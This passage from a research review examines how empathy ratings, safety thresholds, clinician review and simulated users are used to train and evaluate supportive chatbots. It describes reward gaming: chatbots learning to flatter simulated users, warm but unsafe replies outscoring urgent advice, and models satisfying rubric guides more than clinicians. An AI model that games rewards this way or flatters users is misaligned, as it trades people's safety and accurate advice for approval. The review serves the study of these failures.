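A developer who accepts that empathy ratings can reward the wrong replies has three broad options. The first is to keep training on the rating and improve it. The second is to keep it as one signal among several and limit what it can outweigh. The third is to stop training on it and use it only to find replies that are too cold.

The best argument for keeping the rating is that raters' preference for warmth can affect the training data even when nobody asks them about empathy. A developer who collects separate empathy ratings can at least measure how much those ratings depend on a response's length or flattery.

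The argument for keeping the empathy rating but adding constraints is that it contains some useful information, since observers' ratings of therapists' empathy modestly predict clients' outcomes. The worst replies are usually warm but wrong, and rules could stop a high score for warmth from making up for the error.

One argument for dropping the rating is that a chatbot only needs to be warm enough. Ruben and colleagues' results suggest that wording affects ratings most when some replies are curt, so a higher rating may mean little once replies are reasonably kind. A rating also stays informative for longer if nobody optimises for it.

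Clinicians and LLM judges have both been poor at spotting conversations that recipients disliked. Developers who want to find cold replies should probably rely on users' complaints.

### Different raters

Using recipients instead of contractors as raters is the most direct way to address the first validity test, whether the rating tracks the recipient's experience. It does little to help the rating pass the other two tests, because patients can be lenient and people give high ratings to replies that wrongly take their side.

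People also want different amounts of empathy. In the *SENSE-7* study, Suh and colleagues found that users who scored higher on cognitive reappraisal, the habit of managing emotions by rethinking a situation, wanted less empathy from the chatbot when they discussed personal or work problems. A reward model could account for such differences if it were given information about them, but it might not use that information well. Ghate and colleagues gave models a profile of a user's values and preferred style and asked which of two replies would suit that user. The best models were right less than 75% of the time with the full profile and over 99% of the time with only the relevant preferences. The second figure is high partly because the researchers kept only examples that GPT-4.1 got right under that condition. When values and style conflicted, the models tended to follow style.

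Raters who share the recipients' illness are easier to recruit than the recipients themselves, but two groups of people with cancer reached opposite conclusions about chatbots' empathy. Clinicians are more useful for the third test, which concerns benefit, because they can recognise dangerous advice. But they predict harm rather than observe it, and they often disagree. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) describes an early trial of a safety test for chatbots that talk to people at risk of suicide. Fifteen licensed clinicians rated simulated conversations in broad categories. They agreed 48% of the time on whether the chatbot had detected the risk and 36% on whether it had responded appropriately.

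### More specific questions

Developers can also replace "How empathic is this reply?" with questions about specific behaviours. This should help with the second test, because a rater looking for a specific behaviour has less room to reward length or a pleasant tone.

Shetty, Gregor and colleagues (2026), in *Defining and Assessing Empathic Communication in Patient Portal Secure Messages*, adapted a coding system for face-to-face consultations to the messages that patients send their doctors. Coders first check whether the patient has given the clinician an opening for empathy by stating an emotion, reporting progress or describing a difficulty. They then assign the clinician's reply to one of five levels, from lowest to highest:

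| Level | What the clinician does |
|---|---|
| Denial | Ignores or contradicts what the patient said |
| Implicit recognition | Responds only indirectly, for example by telling a patient in severe pain to book an appointment |
| Acknowledgement | Deals with the problem, for example by asking whether a cyst is less inflamed and offering a different antibiotic |
| Confirmation | Treats the patient's experience as legitimate, for example by saying "so sorry to hear that" |
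| Shared feeling or experience | Reports the same emotion or a similar experience |

Two coders agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.77 for patients' openings and 0.91 for clinicians' replies. But they had refined the definitions together on 500 messages, so new coders might agree less. The check also covered only 100 patient messages. At the rates in the full sample, about 40 of those would have had both an opening and a reply.

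A coding system can be reliable and still measure the wrong thing. This one ranks a clinician who says sorry above one who asks the right question about an antibiotic. Both replies to the woman with the scan would probably count as confirmation, although only the short one explains the word "suspicious". A chatbot could reach the top level only by claiming a feeling or experience it may not have. No patients rated the messages. In psychotherapy, the number of empathic statements did not predict recovery. Shetty and colleagues accept that mental health care may need a stricter standard, in which clinicians ask questions and listen reflectively.

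The system may be more useful for finding poor replies than for rewarding good ones. Of 483 replies, 57 fell into the bottom two levels, and most of these deflected the patient without dealing with the problem. A developer could look for the same failure in a chatbot's replies without rewarding it for every expression of sympathy.

### Equal length

Two repairs aim specifically at length. In length-controlled scoring, the developer adds a term for length to the Bradley-Terry formula:

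P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid[(r_A − r_B) + γ(L_A − L_B)]

L_A and L_B are the lengths of the replies, and γ is the effect of each extra word on raters' choices. After estimating γ, the developer drops the length term and trains the chatbot on r alone. If 60% of raters choose the longer of two replies that show equal understanding, the length term can account for the whole gap of 0.41, so both replies get equal rewards.

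This works only if length and helpfulness vary separately in the data. If longer replies nearly always explain more, the formula may attribute the value of the explanation to length, and the developer then discards that value. Length-matched pairs avoid this problem because raters compare only replies of about the same length. However, these pairs contain no information about how long a reply should be, so the reward model has to extrapolate when the chatbot writes a much longer one.

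Neither method removes the influence of stock sympathy or other wording, and little direct evidence shows that either improves empathy ratings. Bharadwaj and colleagues' correction barely brought reward models' length preferences closer to people's. Penalizing length can also create other faults, so a developer who controls length should check whether flattery or overconfidence has increased.

### Safety as a threshold

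Suppose a 58-year-old man tells a chatbot that he has had a tight pain across his chest and down one arm for half an hour. He thinks it is work stress and doesn't want to make a fuss. In a warm reply, the chatbot sympathises at length, explains that stress can tighten the chest, and suggests slow breathing and a doctor's appointment this week. In a plain reply, it tells him to call an ambulance now because this could be a heart attack.

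Suppose a developer scores each reply from 0 to 10 on empathy, accuracy and safety, then combines the scores in a weighted sum, with empathy counting for half and the other two for a quarter each. The developer could instead require at least 6 for accuracy and 8 for safety, and reward empathy only in replies that meet both thresholds.

| Reply | Empathy | Accuracy | Safety | Weighted sum | Reward with thresholds |
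|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 9 | 7 | 3 | 7.00 | 0 |
| Plain | 4 | 9 | 10 | 6.75 | 4 |

The weighted sum ranks the warm reply higher, even though that reply could lead to the man's death. Applying the thresholds reverses the ranking. The warm reply scores fairly well on accuracy because what it tells him about stress is true.

Different weights would correct this particular ranking. With 0.4 for empathy and 0.3 for each of the others, the plain reply wins by 7.3 to 6.6. But three extra points for empathy would still offset four lost points for safety, and training tends to produce such trades. The harmonic mean, which the PERM reward uses to combine its empathy scores, limits these trades but doesn't rule them out. It would rank the plain reply first, by 6.5 to 5.1, but a reply with 10 for empathy, 10 for accuracy and 5 for safety would beat both with 7.5.

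A better reply would give the same urgent advice and add that ambulance crews would much rather check him and find nothing wrong. With 7 for empathy, 9 for accuracy and 10 for safety, it would win under either method. The thresholds matter most when the chatbot hasn't drafted a reply like this. A developer could encourage such replies by having the model write its advice first and then revise only the tone, as in the experiment on receptive rewriting.

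Thresholds meet part of the third test by ruling out some harmful replies, but they depend on how accurately the judge assesses safety. Suppose a judge wrongly passes 10% of unsafe replies, and its errors are independent. If a chatbot drafts 16 unsafe replies, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9^16, or 81%. If that reply is also the warmest of those that pass, it earns the highest reward. A chatbot could also satisfy a badly designed threshold by telling every user to go to hospital, so the developer has to penalise false alarms too.

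*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version of the suicide-risk test, which rates support and safety separately. One language model plays 100 invented users, 90 of whom have some level of suicide risk, in conversations with the chatbot. A second model then rates each conversation on five dimensions: detecting risk, asking about it, guiding the user to human care, being supportive, and respecting the limits of AI. For each dimension, the second model works through questions about possible failures, starting with the most severe. The first failure it finds determines the rating, and it gives a rating of "best practice" only if it finds none.

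The test reports the five dimensions separately, so a supportive tone can't make up for failing to ask about suicide. However, it doesn't set an overall pass mark, so a developer would have to choose one. It also evaluates finished chatbots, so it provides no direct evidence about training on such scores.

More specific questions seem to have made raters more consistent. In the validation study, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians used a 30-item form with guidance for each item. Belli and colleagues report a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77 among clinicians, and at least 0.77 between clinicians and LLM judges. The clinicians had been calibrated beforehand, so the questions may not fully explain the agreement. The earlier LLM judge had matched clinicians most often on whether the chatbot was validating and collaborative (60%) and least often on how well it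 probed suicide risk (41%). That judge never rated the chatbot's behaviour "actively damaging", whereas clinicians did so 7% of the time.

### Clinical review at OpenAI

OpenAI already uses clinicians' judgements of specific behaviour in its HealthBench benchmark. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) describes it as having 5,000 health conversations and scoring criteria written by physicians. It involved 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. Leading models doubled their average scores within a year, but their worst-case performance was a third lower. The average would therefore be a poor guide to how a model handles the chest-pain message on a bad attempt.

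OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) covers psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on AI. The company wrote detailed guides to desired and undesired replies in each area and used them to teach the model and measure its progress. More than 170 clinicians wrote ideal replies, rated safety or gave advice. Psychiatrists and psychologists also reviewed more than 1,800 replies and compared the updated GPT-5 with earlier models.

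| Area | Fall in undesired replies since GPT-4o, judged by clinicians | Compliance in automated tests, earlier GPT-5 to updated GPT-5 | Implied fall in non-compliant replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 39% | 27% to 92% | 89% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% | 77% to 91% | 61% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% | 50% to 97% | 94% |

Clinicians saw a clear improvement, but a smaller one than the automated tests measured. The two kinds of assessment used different conversations and different older models, so the gap could have several causes. The model may have learned to satisfy the guides more than to satisfy clinicians. The choice of test cases may also have exaggerated the automated gains. OpenAI built the tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases where its existing models fell short, and a new model usually does better on cases chosen because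 an old one failed.

The clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable or undesirable in 71% to 77% of comparisons. If half the replies were undesirable, two people judging at random would agree 50% of the time, and agreement corrected for chance would be only about 0.42 to 0.54. If four fifths of the replies were in one category, the corrected agreement would fall to between 0.09 and 0.28. A threshold based on one clinician's verdict would therefore be unreliable for borderline replies, so a developer would need several clinicians or narrower questions.

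OpenAI has also moved away from simply trading safety against helpfulness. It says the method it used to train GPT-5, called safe completions, teaches the model to be as helpful as possible within safety limits. This resembles a threshold, though OpenAI's description doesn't give the reward formula. In later work on recognising risks that emerge gradually, OpenAI tested "safety summaries" and found that users had no meaningful preference for or against them in everyday chats. This suggests the summaries don't spoil ordinary conversations, but testing them in such chats can't show whether they help someone in danger.

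### Later outcomes

Rewarding the model for what happens to users after the conversation would address the third test most directly. The woman with the scan could report on Thursday whether she had understood what "suspicious" meant and whether she had told her husband.

Noise makes such answers hard to use for training. To have an 80% chance of detecting a standardised difference d between two versions of a chatbot, a trial needs about

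2 × (2.8 / d)² users per version

A trial would need about 1,570 users per version to detect a change in well-being of 0.1 standard deviations after a month of use, and about 157,000 to detect a change of 0.01 standard deviations from altering one reply. Well-being outcomes are therefore better suited to choosing between finished models than to scoring the thousands of individual replies that a reward model learns from.

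Follow-up also takes time, and people who are doing badly may be the least likely to answer. Well under half of the Character.AI users in the year-long study completed the second survey. Serious harm is especially hard to study because it is rare. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and far fewer will attempt suicide. To find out what happened to these users, a company would have to contact them about very private conversations and link their answers to the stored text.

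Following up only with volunteers would reduce the privacy problem, though volunteers may differ from other users. The developer could ask them the next day whether they had understood the advice or sought care. Their answers would help the developer decide whether to release a model, but training directly on them could teach a chatbot to make people feel helped whether or not they had been.

### Simulated users

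Simulated users avoid the delay and most of the privacy problems. In *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), the language model DeepSeek-V3 played people looking for support. Each simulated user had a personality, a background story and a hidden wish, such as wanting someone to listen. After every reply from the chatbot, DeepSeek-V3 reasoned about how the user would feel and updated the user's emotion score on a scale of 0 to 100. The final score, divided by 100, was the chatbot's reward for the whole conversation.

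The researchers trained a small Qwen model on 500 of these scenarios. Its average final emotion score on 100 test scenarios rose from 13.3 to 79.2, while its math score barely changed. Scoring the whole conversation has an advantage over collecting preferences about single replies, because a chatbot that misunderstands someone can still get a good reward by recovering.

But DeepSeek-V3 also simulated the users in the test, so the result mainly shows that the chatbot learned to write replies that DeepSeek-V3 scores highly. In 66 of the 500 training scenarios, the user wanted the chatbot to agree that they were not at fault, and in another 57 they wanted praise. Justified criticism of these users would probably lower the reward. In 132 scenarios, the user wanted help with self-reflection or a critical analysis of what had gone wrong, so the simulator didn't reward flattery everywhere. Even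 so, the chatbot praised users much more often as training went on, and it still rarely gave advice. The tests of general ability covered mathematics, coding and following instructions, so they would not reveal sycophancy.

Wang and colleagues also tried a stricter simulator. The standard one might respond well to general encouragement, but the stricter one revealed less and required the chatbot to address the hidden wish. Chatbots trained on the stricter simulator performed worse, even when tested on it (44.7, compared with 59.6 for those trained on the standard one). The researchers suggest that it gave the chatbot too little positive feedback to learn from. Strict safety thresholds could cause the same problem early in training.

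Most of the evidence that the emotion score is valid comes from *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the simulator. The paper reports a correlation of 0.82 between the emotion score and the Barrett-Lennard inventory. However, DeepSeek-V3 completed the inventory, not therapy clients. It wrote the simulated users' private thoughts and then rated them against the inventory's statements, so the correlation shows that the model is consistent with itself.

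In a separate check, four people read 100 conversations and judged whether the user's mood should rise or fall. On average, they agreed with the simulator 85% of the time and with one another 79%. This is better evidence, but all four were outside observers judging an invented user's feelings. The first validity test would require comparing the simulator's scores with ratings from real people who had just had the same conversations.

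Experiments with real people give reason for caution about training with simulated users. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained one assistant with a language model told to play a user, and another with a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages. They asked 283 people to compare the assistants. The first beat the untrained assistant in 51% of comparisons, no better than chance, although it had earned higher rewards in training. The second won 58%. The tasks were general ones such as writing and editing, so the result may not carry over to emotional support, and the study measured which assistant people preferred rather than whether they benefited.

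A simulator can also be too easy to satisfy. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on the same customer-service tasks. The simulators were more cooperative than the people, rarely showed realistic frustration, and gave more positive feedback. GPT-5.1 overestimated the overall quality of the interactions by 18% of the rating scale. Fine-tuning did not guarantee realism. UserLM-8B, a specialised simulator of the kind that Suh, Raj and colleagues built on, scored 62 out of 100 for resemblance to people, below GPT-5.1's 74.

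Researchers often validate simulated patients by asking professionals how realistic the patients seem. In *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026), nine practitioners rated simulated patients with substance use problems above the midpoint for realism, though one objected to clinical phrases such as "functional reward". *PSI-Bench* (2026) instead compares simulated patients with depression to a human reference. It notes that researchers who use simulators to generate training data for counselling models have given less priority to designing and evaluating the patients.

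A simulator can express emotions convincingly and still be a poor model of someone in danger. *PatientAct* (2026) found that existing simulators were fairly good at showing appropriate emotions and keeping a consistent character, but weaker at disclosing information at a natural pace and resisting the therapist. A chatbot trained with these simulators would get little practice with a user who hides a suicidal thought for ten messages and then refuses help.
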